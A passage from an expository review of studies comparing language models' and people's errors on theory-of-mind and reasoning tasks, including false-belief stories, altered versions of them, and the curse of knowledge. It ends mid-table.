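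The "people" column shows how often the *majority* was right, with about 50 people judging each statement in each version, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that the average person scored 90%. If each person had a 70% chance of being right and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. Where the column is below 100%, at least half the people gave the same wrong answer on at least one statement. Those shared mistakes are the best place to look for humanlike errors in a model.

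The published figures are enough to check whether GPT-4 made them too. Out of 280 answers, the human majority got 253 right and GPT-4 got 248. Street and colleagues compared the two with McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that one side got right and the other got wrong. If *b* is the number that only people got right and *c* the number that only GPT-4 got right, the usual corrected form of the test is

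(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The majority answered 253 questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 248. The reported McNemar statistic, with continuity correction, is 0.410, which implies that only one of the two was right on 39 questions. The majority alone was right on 22 of these, and GPT-4 alone on 17. The majority got 27 questions wrong in all, so GPT-4 must also have missed 10 of those 27. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have overlapped on about 3 questions. The error consistency κ is about 0.26.

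With only two possible answers, missing the same statement means giving the same wrong answer, so these ten mistakes count as humanlike. They may come from just three or four distinct statements, though, and a badly worded statement could mislead both people and machines. GPT-4's other 22 mistakes were on statements that most people judged correctly. Although the totals were nearly equal, at 90% and 89%, more of GPT-4's mistakes differed from people's than matched them.

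GPT-4 did worse on other tests of nested belief. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes one where it was nearly perfect on simpler questions but much worse on ones like "Where does Alex think Sally thinks Anne thinks the milk is?" Street and colleagues would call this a fourth-order question, and GPT-4 also did worst on that order in their test.

A question with many layers may not require reasoning about all of them. If Alex, Sally and Anne all watched someone put the milk in the fridge and nothing happened afterward, the answer to the question above is "the fridge". *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) audited the hardest questions in three widely used tests and found that only 36%, 7% and 3% of them required reasoning about every layer. In Hi-ToM, the last of the three, a test-taker could answer 85% of the fourth-order questions correctly by giving either the object's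 real location or the answer to a question with fewer layers. The audit did not cover Street and colleagues' stories.

### Familiar stories and perfect scores

Classic false-belief stories and their correct answers are all over the internet, so they are probably in most training data, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn report near-perfect scores on classic stories for models including GPT-5. They also found that the models sometimes remarked in their reasoning that a story was a classic false-belief test.

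*XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) checked whether models would reproduce stories from three test collections. Some of the output matched stories or story patterns from ToMi, an older collection based on the Sally story. None matched the two newer collections, which use conversations and negotiations. The newer material may still have been in the training data, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

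Researchers usually check for memorization by writing new stories. Strachan and colleagues wrote some for every test that was already public, and GPT-4 did about as well on them as on the originals, so it was probably not reciting answers. GPT-3.5 did worse on the new faux pas stories, but it had done so badly on the old ones that memory could hardly have been helping it. GPT-4 could still have learned the pattern that the old and new stories share, and Strachan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes new stories a weak control for the false belief and faux pas tests. The control is stronger for the tests of hints and strange stories, where the test-taker has to write an explanation.

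Translating the tests is another partial remedy for memorization. Holl-Etten and colleagues ran their tests in German as well as English, expecting that models had seen less of the German material. On the test about why characters say things, GPT-4 scored 89% in German and 64% in English. If memory of the English originals explained the scores, GPT-4 should have done better in English. The researchers could not explain the difference.

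*Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), a letter about an earlier study of false-belief tests, recommends borrowing from research on animals. Researchers in that field have spent decades designing experiments to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, and they rely on many kinds of evidence instead of one decisive test.

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) notes that models score close to the maximum on several older tests, which leaves few failures to analyze. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes a broader evaluation of 22 models, including GPT-5.1, that still found uneven performance and persistent weak spots.

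A model can also score too high to resemble people. *Can large language models reproduce humans' perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* cites a study in which six models averaged 81% on emotional intelligence tests, compared with 56% for people in the original studies of those tests. A model with that lead must be getting many questions right that people get wrong, so if asked to predict people's answers, it could fail to reproduce a human bias.

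Even a perfect score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. *OmniToM* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the usual final questions and on extracting and classifying the beliefs in a story. Sometimes a model answered every final question correctly but recorded that a character knew about an event that had happened in their absence. In Sally's story, this would be like answering that she will look in the basket while also recording that she knows Anne moved the chocolate to the box.

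## The same problem with its details changed

A language model that has only learned how a familiar story goes will probably give the wrong answer if someone changes a detail that the answer depends on. Researchers have tested this by altering what a character can see, hear or remember, so that the right answer changes, and checking whether the model's answer changes with it.

### Ullman's eight alterations

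Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave language models newly written false-belief stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside. GPT-3.5 had to continue the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", and it gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%. In Kosinski's first results, the model performed at about the level of nine-year-old children.

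Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so she has no reason to trust the label, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability. Ullman made three more changes to this story and four to another, in which John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is at school.

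| | Change | What the character should believe | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| 1B | Sam can't read | Nothing in particular | 98% |
| 1C | A friend Sam trusts has told her it's popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| 1D | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | Popcorn | 87% |
| 2A | The containers are transparent | Cat is in its new place | 94% |
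| 2B | The cat sits *on* the containers, not in them | Cat is in its new place | 97% |
| 2C | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | Cat is in its new place | 97% |
| 2D | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Cat is in its new place | 99% |

The last result is perhaps the most damaging, because Mark put the cat in the box himself and a reader only has to remember that. Ullman suspected that GPT-3.5's training data contained many stories like Sally's, in which the right answer is always the place the object was moved from.

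GPT-3.5 did better on 1A with a different question. When the story went on to say that Sam was delighted and "loves eating", the model preferred "popcorn" by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported the opposite, because an accidental double space in the prompt had made "chocolate" the likelier answer. No reader would change their mind about Sam because of an extra space. This brittleness is also a reason to be careful with results that rest on one wording of one story.

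Ullman argues that a few failures like these should outweigh many successes. If a machine gets a hundred products like 3 × 7 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized answers instead of learning to multiply. This argument is persuasive only if the failures come from a flaw in the ability being tested. A pupil who multiplies well can still get 213 × 261 wrong by miscopying it.

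Kosinski's later version of the study dealt with part of the problem. It had 40 tasks, each with a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to pass a task, so one that always named the original location would pass none. A model guessing between two answers would pass a task about once in 65,000 attempts. GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the tasks, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in past studies.

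### What GPT-4 missed about the transparent container

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) added one phrase at a time to the story with the transparent container to find out where the models went wrong. They call this method SCALPEL. In one of their 14 scenarios, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model must say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Each model answered each version of each scenario 20 times.

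| What the story says | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| ...and anyone can see inside it | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| ...and recognizes what *it says* | not tested | 27% |
| ...and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| ...and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |

There were only two possible answers, so guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-4 scored 20%, which means it chose the label most of the time. Explaining what "transparent" means didn't help, and mentioning that Anna looked helped somewhat. Stating that she recognized the contents produced the large gain. A sentence of the same length about recognizing the label helped little, so the extra words alone don't explain the improvement.

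Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching the story to ones it had seen, because the version with the added sentence was no closer to the classic story than the version without it. Keller and Eisenmann attribute many of these errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world. A model that learned from text has never seen a transparent bag, so it may fail to infer that someone looking at one knows what it holds, even if it reasons well about beliefs.

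That reading is a little generous. Working out what someone knows from what they can see is a large part of understanding belief, as Pi and colleagues point out, and the sentence that brought GPT-4 to 90% came close to stating Anna's belief. The experiment does show that GPT-4 could use a belief once the story included it. But people seldom mention such beliefs. Someone describing a colleague who picked up a clear jar wouldn't add that the colleague recognized what was in it.

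### Reasoning models on new versions of the stories

The models in these experiments answered without writing out intermediate steps. De Haan and colleagues tested whether reasoning models do better. In January 2026 they reported results for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok-3-mini, and Claude with and without reasoning.

These models made few mistakes on the classic stories, though some of them misread sarcasm or a double bluff.

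Ullman's stories had been online since 2023 and could have been in the training data, so de Haan and colleagues wrote new ones on the same principles. The bag of popcorn became a shoe box full of toys, and the cat became a flower. An answer earned full marks if both it and the reasoning were right, and half marks if it was close or if the model corrected itself when asked to explain. Averaging the published marks gives:

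| | 1A–1D and 2C (ten questions) | 2A: transparent containers | 2B: on, not in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok-3-mini | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude, reasoning off | 70% | 0% | 0% |

This is a big improvement on GPT-3.5, which failed on every one of these alterations. Some of the remaining errors are debatable. GPT-5's only zero in the first column came from a story in which a driver who can't read comes to a road sign. The question was which way he would turn, and the story gives no way to know.

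Without reasoning, Claude made some odd mistakes. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Claude answered that Jake believed the box held shoes, because the label would override his memory. Asked why, it reversed its answer and pointed out that Jake had packed the box. De Haan and colleagues take cases like this as evidence that the model could already solve the problem but didn't reliably find the solution, and that training in reasoning mainly adds reliability. The gain from 70% to 100% fits their account. The reversal is weaker support, because asking "Why?" can suggest that the first answer was wrong. The researchers also had no access to the version of Claude from before this training, which would have made a better comparison.

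### The flower on the chest

This is the problem that every model failed. Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower from the chest onto a suitcase and goes out. Adu comes back and enters the room. Where will he look for the flower?

The flower was on top of the chest, so as Adu walks in, he can see that the chest is bare and the flower is on the suitcase. He no longer has a false belief, and he will go to the suitcase. If the flower had been *in* the chest, he would have to open the lid to learn that it was gone, and he would look there first. The story adds that he doesn't know what happened while he was away, but this is irrelevant because he can see the flower on the suitcase without knowing how it got there.

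In its reasoning, Claude listed the events correctly and noted that Adu hadn't seen Lin move the flower. It then called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest.

The new item could be clearer, because it leaves out the sentence in Ullman's version where John looks around the room. A careful reader could take the question to be about the moment Adu opens the door, when he still expects to find the flower on the chest. GPT-3.5 failed even with the sentence about looking around, but that doesn't show whether GPT-5 would.

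De Haan and colleagues suggest that 2A and 2B are easy only for someone who can picture the room and see the flower on the suitcase at once. A language model has to reason in several steps about surfaces, containers and lines of sight. They see a similar problem in one of the sarcasm stories. A boy cleaning the kitchen opens a cabinet, and a bag of flour falls out and bursts. His father walks in and says how clean everything is. Claude and Grok-3-mini considered sarcasm but answered that the father hadn't noticed the mess, which is hard to believe if you picture the kitchen.

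The rival explanation is that the models recognized a familiar story and gave its usual answer. Claude's remark about a classic task supports this, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Ullman's 2D is better evidence, at least for GPT-3.5, because the question about Mark can be answered without picturing the room. De Haan and colleagues also wrote a new version of 2D, which could have helped decide between the explanations for newer models, but they report no scores for it.

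They do reproduce another group's scores on a reworded collection of Sally-like stories, in which the character's belief is sometimes false and sometimes true. OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model, took this test at three levels of effort:

| | Belief is false | Belief is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 64.5% |
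| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 38.5% | 80.5% | 59.5% |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini became nearly perfect on false beliefs but much worse on true ones, so its average hardly changed. We would expect this if extra reasoning made it more likely to treat every story as a false-belief story, without making it better at telling the two kinds apart. Someone who tested it only on false beliefs would have seen a large improvement. OpenAI's o1 didn't follow this pattern. It stayed above 95% on false beliefs at every level of effort and improved from 37% to 49% on true ones.

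Familiarity can't be the whole explanation either, because 2C has the same plot as 2B and the reasoning models solved it. The difference may be in how the character learns the truth. 2C states that Lin told Adu about the move and that Adu believed him, and 1A, the story with the see-through shoe box, states that you can see what is inside. In 2A and 2B, the reader has to infer that Adu sees the flower. So the models seem to have used what the stories stated, but given the usual answer when they had to infer what someone could see. GPT-4 had the same trouble with Anna's ice cream.

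On this account, a model could solve 2B without a mental picture, by writing down that the flower is in plain view and that Adu has therefore seen it. A simple test would be to add that sentence to the story. If the models then answered "the suitcase", they had been missing the inference. If they still answered "the chest", they were following the familiar plot despite what they had read.

### One decision in two settings

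A more drastic change keeps the logic of a problem and replaces everything else. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, built two small worlds this way. In the first, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. He can't see inside either, but he has beliefs about the contents, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. In the second world, the containers are replaced by two films at a festival where he doesn't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and each is action, romance or both.

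Walking to the basket corresponds to waiting for the later film. Either is worth the trouble only if Jason thinks the nearer option has nothing he likes and the farther one has something he likes. This is true in four of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes, so it is sensible to predict that he will choose the nearer option in the other 23, or 85%.

Muchovej and colleagues gave GPT-4o every combination and recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. They compared its predictions with those of several simple sets of rules, such as one that considers only distance and one that combines beliefs, desires and costs as people are thought to. GPT-4o's predictions matched the humanlike rules best in both worlds, though less closely with films than with fruit.

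They then checked whether GPT-4o's answers in one world matched its own answers in the other. They also reversed the problem, giving the model Jason's choice and asking what he believed or liked. If the model applied the same principles to both worlds, the correlations should have been close to 1.

| GPT-4o's task | Correlation between the two worlds |
|---|---|
| Predicting what Jason will do | .48 |
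| Inferring what he believes | .78 |
| Inferring what he likes | .18 |
| Inferring both together | .39 |

GPT-4o's estimates of what a character likes in one world barely predicted its estimates in the other, even though the inference is the same. If Jason thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, and he walks to the basket, he probably doesn't like oranges. If he thinks the early film is a romance and the late one is an action film, and he waits for the late one, he probably doesn't like romances.

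A third study tested whether the model was consistent within a single world. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that Jason will walk to the basket with probability 0.9 if he likes only apples, but 0.3 if he likes both fruits. Now it learns that he walked. If both tastes were equally likely beforehand, its own predictions commit it to a definite answer about how likely he is to like only apples:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

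If the model's direct answer differs from the figure its predictions imply, its predictions and explanations don't come from one consistent view of Jason. Muchovej and colleagues compared the two. They also ran a more lenient check, in which they gave the model its own inferences about Jason and asked what he would do. The model failed if, for example, it explained his walk by saying that he likes both fruits, then predicted that someone who likes both would open the box. A model could pass this check with strange assumptions about people if it applied them consistently.

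The researchers expected near-perfect consistency on both checks, but GPT-4o fell short on both, in both worlds. They conclude that its predictions are unrelated to its inferences, but falling short of perfect consistency doesn't support a claim that strong.

The comparison between the worlds also needs some caution. A reasonable person might accept a walk of 50 steps and refuse a wait of 85 minutes, or the reverse. The correct prediction is also the same in most cases, so the correlations partly reflect small changes in the model's confidence. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o only with sets of rules and with itself, so their results don't show how well people's answers correlate across the two worlds. GPT-4o was already old when the paper came out in February 2026. They tested the May 2024 version, which isn't a reasoning model, in November 2024.

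### Shortcuts in generated stories

Rewriting stories by hand is slow, and models may later train on the results. In *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, Getachew and Saparov (2025) generated new stories with a program called StorySim. Characters wander between rooms, usually for 100 moves, and those in the same room see where the others go. The program fixes a few key moves and fills in the rest at random. For example, Bob and Alice meet in room 4, and Bob sees her leave for room 3. She later moves to room 1 without his knowledge. The model is then asked where Bob thinks Alice is.

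The answer is room 3. Someone who confused their own knowledge with Bob's would say room 1. Getachew and Saparov thought language models might make this mistake too, especially when Alice's last move came late in the story, but they found no significant sign of it. When GPT-4, R1 and o3-mini named a wrong room, it was most often room 4, where Alice and Bob had first met. Getachew and Saparov call this the first-common-location shortcut.

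Room 4 is a strange answer, because Alice isn't there and Bob watched her leave. The curse of knowledge can't explain it, since the answer matches neither what the reader knows nor what Bob knows. It may be an alien error, but we would have to check what mistakes people make on the same stories to be sure.

The models also failed in ways that had little to do with beliefs. GPT-4 most often replied that it didn't have enough information, even though it had been told that it did. It had similarly avoided giving a definite answer about Lisa and the curtains. R1 often wrote such long reasoning that it ran out of room before answering. o3-mini was the best of the models on questions like the one about Bob but the worst on what Bob thinks Charlie thinks, where it took the first-common-location shortcut far more often than GPT-4 or R1.

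Familiarity with the story affected scores here too. GPT-4 and R1 both scored 100% on the usual Sally story, told in five events, but on random stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87%.

Getachew and Saparov also tried to separate reasoning about beliefs from following the story. They asked models where Bob thinks Charlie thinks Alice is, and also where Alice went when the three were together. Both questions have the same answer, but every model did better on the second. They take this as evidence that beliefs are harder for the models than events. But the second question also specifies which moment to look for, while the first leaves the model to work that out, so some of the gap may come from the difficulty of searching a long story.

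### What people score on altered stories

A mistake counts as brittle only if people find the changed problem easy, and most of these studies didn't include human participants. Ullman, Pi and colleagues, and de Haan and colleagues tested only language models on their altered stories.

In a follow-up to their main study, Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people alterations like Ullman's. The GPT models did poorly, as before, but people also failed on half of the alterations. According to Pi and colleagues, the transparent container was among the ones people found difficult. GPT-3.5's best-known mistake may therefore be less specific to machines than it looks. One-word changes to familiar puzzles can likewise mislead both people and models. Strachan and colleagues couldn't tell whether people and models had followed the familiar script or had overlooked physical facts, such as what transparency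 allows someone to see.

This doesn't make the machine errors humanlike across the board. People handled the other half of the alterations, while GPT-3.5 had failed all eight. To classify the error on 2B, we would need to know how often people say Adu will go to the chest when they read the exact version the models read. If a third of them did, it would be hard to keep calling the alteration trivial.

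The generated stories have a clearer human baseline, though a small one. Twelve students answered questions about 50 stories each and averaged 96%, or about 24 mistakes in 600 answers. Getachew and Saparov don't report which wrong rooms the students chose.

The tests also lag behind the models. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues published *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, their study of economic games, in August 2026, but they collected their data on language models between August and October 2025, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5. De Haan and colleagues' results on 2A and 2B also stop at GPT-5. Getachew and Saparov have since updated their study with models accessed in spring 2026, including GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. All of these still did far worse on questions about nested beliefs than on questions about events, and GPT-5.4's score on nested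 beliefs was within nine points of GPT-4's.

None of these results covers a model released in the second half of 2026. Newer models may well predict that Adu will go to the suitcase, but de Haan and colleagues have now published his story and explained the right answer, so a correct answer to that exact story would be weak evidence. Ullman foresaw this problem in 2023 and declined to provide a systematic set of alterations because developers could train models to pass it.

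## Whether models share known human biases

Researchers alter stories to find mistakes that language models make and people don't. They can also choose a task on which people err in a known way and check whether models err that way too. A perfect score is then evidence that a model differs from people. Nearly all adults pass the Sally story, so this test needs a harder version that still misleads some of them.

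### Four containers and a violin

Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, made the false-belief task more sensitive by asking for percentages instead of a single answer. Participants read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. While she is away, her sister Denise moves the violin to a different container, then rearranges all four containers so that the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants gave the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each container.

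Some participants read that the violin was now in the red container, others that it was in the purple one, and others only that it was in "another container". Vicki knows the same amount in every version, so participants' answers should not depend on which version they read.

| What the participant knew | Rating of blue (where Vicki left it) | Rating of red (in blue's old spot) |
|---|---|---|
| The violin is in another container | 71% | 23% |
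| The violin is in the red container | 59% | 34% |
| The violin is in the purple container | about the same as 71% | 19% |

Knowing that the violin was in the red container raised that container's rating by 11 points, but knowing that it was in the purple container did not reliably raise purple's rating. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults' knowledge distorts their judgment of Vicki when they can find a reason for her to act as if she shared it. She might plausibly return to where she left the violin and open the red container, but she has no reason to try the purple one.

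The original study had only about 50 people per version. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran it seven more times with about 3,000 people in all. The original effect of 11 points was 0.47 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Their new estimate was 0.20 standard deviations, or about 5 points. In their largest experiment, with 917 people, the rating of the red container rose from 17% to 22%.

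Another of the seven experiments makes the cause less certain. People who didn't know where the violin was gave the red container 22%, and people who knew it was in there gave it 33%. But people who knew the violin was in the purple container gave red 31%, and people whose story never mentioned Denise moving the violin gave it 29%. Knowing that the violin is in the red container can't explain those last two figures. Bridgers and Frank's *Replication of 'The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning about False Beliefs'* found no significant effect of knowledge among 225 people recruited online.

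Other studies provide stronger evidence for the curse of knowledge, such as the one in which students listened to a song played backward. In this task, though, a fully humanlike model could shift its answers by only about 5 points.

### Perfect answers and two kinds of failure

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), Yongsatianchot gave the task to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Yongsatianchot varied the names, objects and colors and ran 1,350 trials, 90 for each model setting in each version of the story.

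| | Rating of blue when the violin's location is unknown | Rating of blue when it is known |
|---|---|---|
| People (2007) | 71% | 59% if it is in red |
| GPT-5 | about 100% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | about 77% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12–35% across all versions | 12–35% across all versions |

GPT-5 showed no curse of knowledge at any level of effort. It gave the blue container about 100% and the red one about 0%, even when it was told that the violin was in the red one.

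However, most of the gap between GPT-5 and people has another source. People who didn't know where the violin was still gave the blue container only 71%, compared with GPT-5's 100%, so knowing the violin's location can't explain those 29 points. Some of them may have thought that Vicki would walk to the old spot before noticing that the containers had moved. Allowing some chance of that is reasonable, and GPT-5's complete certainty is arguably less sensible.

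GPT-4o-mini made a mistake that Yongsatianchot calls reality-tracking. It spread its percentages over the places where the violin could be, instead of basing them on where Vicki believed it was. Young children who answer "the box" in the Sally story also go by the facts, but adults rarely do so on this scale.

GPT-4o made the same mistake in 70% of its answers when it wasn't told where the violin was. When it was told, it usually assigned a 100% probability to the blue container, but sometimes assigned it to whichever container was now in the blue one's old position, as if Vicki had remembered the position rather than the color. The extra information therefore improved its answers on average, the opposite of the curse of knowledge.

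People also considered the old spot, but they hedged. The standard deviation of their ratings was 22 points, whereas it would have been about 42 if 23% of them had rated the red container at 100 and the rest had rated it at 0. So GPT-4o errs toward an answer that also tempts people, but its all-or-nothing answers don't resemble theirs.

### Predicting the answers people give

A model's lack of a human bias would matter less if the model could still predict that bias in people. Yongsatianchot therefore ran the task again and asked the models how average participants would answer. GPT-4o-mini again based its answers on the violin's location. People had given figures of 59% to 71% for the blue container. GPT-4o's prediction was too low, and GPT-5's, at 80% to 85%, was too high.

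GPT-5's estimate clearly allowed for some people answering differently than it had. Its written reasoning included a research citation in 46% to 62% of answers, depending on the effort level, typically for the claim that 80% to 90% of people choose the original container. Yongsatianchot points out that such studies usually have two containers, not four, so the model's mistaken estimate seems to rest on a figure from an easier task.

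Only 15% to 21% of the answers mentioned that participants' own knowledge might affect their predictions, while 30% to 36% suggested that Vicki might confuse the container with its position, which attributes the mistake to Vicki instead of the participants. This is a partial case of a missing human bias, as defined earlier, because GPT-5 expected some error but underestimated it.

The human figures come from one small study, so the exact size of GPT-5's error is uncertain, but it probably overestimated people, because Bridgers and Frank's participants gave the blue container only about 67% even when they didn't know where the violin was. The result may not hold for models released since GPT-5, the newest model tested.

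### A bias in the word "thinks"

People and models do share a different bias about beliefs. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In one of their stories, David stores some wine in the garage, and Marta later moves it to the fridge. She does this either while he is out or while he is there to see it. The last sentence breaks off before the final word, and comes in two forms:

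- David thinks the wine is in the...
- David looks for the wine in the...

The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "garage" and "fridge". They also had answers from 613 people, each of whom completed one passage.

Both people and models were more likely to answer "garage" after "thinks" than after "looks for", although the answer should depend only on whether David saw the move. In people, "thinks" multiplied the odds of "garage" by about 2.8. For a reader otherwise equally likely to choose either place, this would raise the chance of "garage" to about 73%.

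A likely reason is that English speakers tend to say "David knows" when David is right, so "David thinks" hints that he may be wrong. Someone who follows the hint will be a little too ready to attribute a false belief to David. That answer is wrong if David watched Marta move the wine, but right if he was out.

The effect in people was at the 49th percentile of the effects in the 41 models. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in text could be enough to produce it. This is plausible, because a model can learn from text alone that "thinks" often goes with mistaken beliefs. But the percentile by itself is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models varied widely and some showed the reverse effect.

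Patterns in text explained much less about how people take into account whether the character had seen the move. Only 14 of the 41 models (34%) reliably changed their answers based on this. The best models chose the right place 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people and 56.4% for the average model.

Trott and colleagues then tried to predict each person's answer from a model's probabilities for the same passage, the verb, and the order in which the story mentioned the two places. Adding whether the character had seen the move improved the prediction for every model, so no model's probabilities had captured everything in the text that people respond to.

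That result applies to the particular models tested and doesn't set a limit on what a machine can learn from text. Most of the 41 were small, and accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in size. Seven larger models, including 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, all responded to what the character had seen and showed the bias from "thinks", but none scored above 73.4%. The researchers left out the strongest commercial models because their developers disclose too little about the training.

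### Shared mistakes on tasks that aren't social

Other researchers have compared the mistakes of people and models in more detail, but on tasks that don't involve other people's minds. Their results can show whether a machine trained on human text picks up human habits of reasoning, but not whether it misjudges people the way humans do.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short problems about everyday cause and effect. In one, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the test-taker must choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The correct answer is "colder", because the soup is on the table, not the stove, but both people and models tended to choose "warmer". Another problem asked whether something is north of a person who turns around, and both groups did better when it was a city than when it was a painting.

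People answered 71% of the problems correctly. The model that matched them best, Google's Gemma 4 12B, was right 61% of the time. Across 22 groups of problems, its performance correlated with people's at 0.89. The match was weaker for individual problems within a group, but it held across the models in general, even after the researchers allowed for how common the words were.

Carelessness doesn't fully explain these mistakes. When a second set of 70 participants later retried some of the problems they had missed, they often repeated their wrong answers and even defended them.

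However, some of the "mistakes" may be sensible readings of an odd story. When coffee was on the table, 79% of people correctly answered that it would get colder. When stew was on the table, fewer than 1% did. Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so almost everybody must have understood the stew problem differently from the researchers. People usually mention a stove because it matters, and stew is normally cooked on one, so readers may have assumed that Ali was heating it.

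Studdiford and Lupyan also identified components inside the models that responded to a problem's subject matter (a painting or a mountain) and others that responded to its logical structure (north or south). Switching off the subject-matter components made Gemma's answers much less like people's, while switching off the structure components did less damage than switching off components at random. So Gemma seems to resemble people because it reacts to familiar content. It is harder to establish whether people produce the same answers in the same way, since nobody ran the equivalent experiment on them.

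The strongest models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, and both avoided mistakes that people commonly make.

At first sight, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, found the opposite. They tested 38 models on 383 logic problems designed to tempt people into a particular wrong conclusion. A published example of this kind of problem uses playing cards:

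- Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack.
- Sally has a king.

About 60% of people conclude that Mary has an ace. But Sally's king doesn't rule out the other possibility, in which John has a queen and someone else has a jack. People seem to match Sally's king to the half of the sentence that mentions a king and forget the other half.

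Among the 38 models, those that users rated more highly made a larger share of their mistakes in the way people do (a rank correlation of 0.36), but they did not get more problems right. Reversing the order of the premises, which also affects people's reasoning, prevented many of the mistakes.

The two results are compatible because Richardson and colleagues looked only at what kinds of wrong answers models gave. A model can make fewer mistakes than people even as its remaining mistakes become more typical of people. They also used a theory to predict people's answers to the 383 problems instead of testing people on them. A correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025.

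The kind of mistake isn't enough to tell whether models share a human bias, as a study of visual puzzles shows. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared over 1,700 people with two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to color the least common shape red and the rest blue. Many people instead colored the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits two of the three examples.

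To study such answers, LeGris and colleagues wrote the correct rule as a short computer program and had a language model search for small edits that would reproduce each mistake. The model found such edits for about half of the wrong answers. Both people and models tended to settle on rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. When GPT-OSS-120B was set to reason less, its mistaken rules became even simpler, and fewer of them fitted any of the examples.

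But people and models often had trouble with different puzzles. The rank correlation between people's success rates and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, while correlations between models ranged from 0.49 to 0.82. Many of these mistakes therefore don't count as humanlike, even though people make the same kind.

### Preferences and probabilities

Economists have tested models on biases in people's own decisions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gave classic psychology questions to four families of models. Some questions were about preferences. For example:

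- You have received $1,000. You can take another $500, or flip a coin for another $1,000 or nothing.
- You have received $2,000. You can give up $500, or flip a coin to lose $1,000 or nothing.

Most people take the sure $500 in the first case and flip the coin in the second. But both cases offer a choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000, so someone who cared only about the final amount would choose the same way both times.

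Other questions were about beliefs, meaning estimates of what is likely given some evidence. (They did not ask what somebody else believes.) Newer and larger models gave more humanlike answers about preferences but more rational answers about likelihood:

| | Older model | Newer, smaller model | Newer, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
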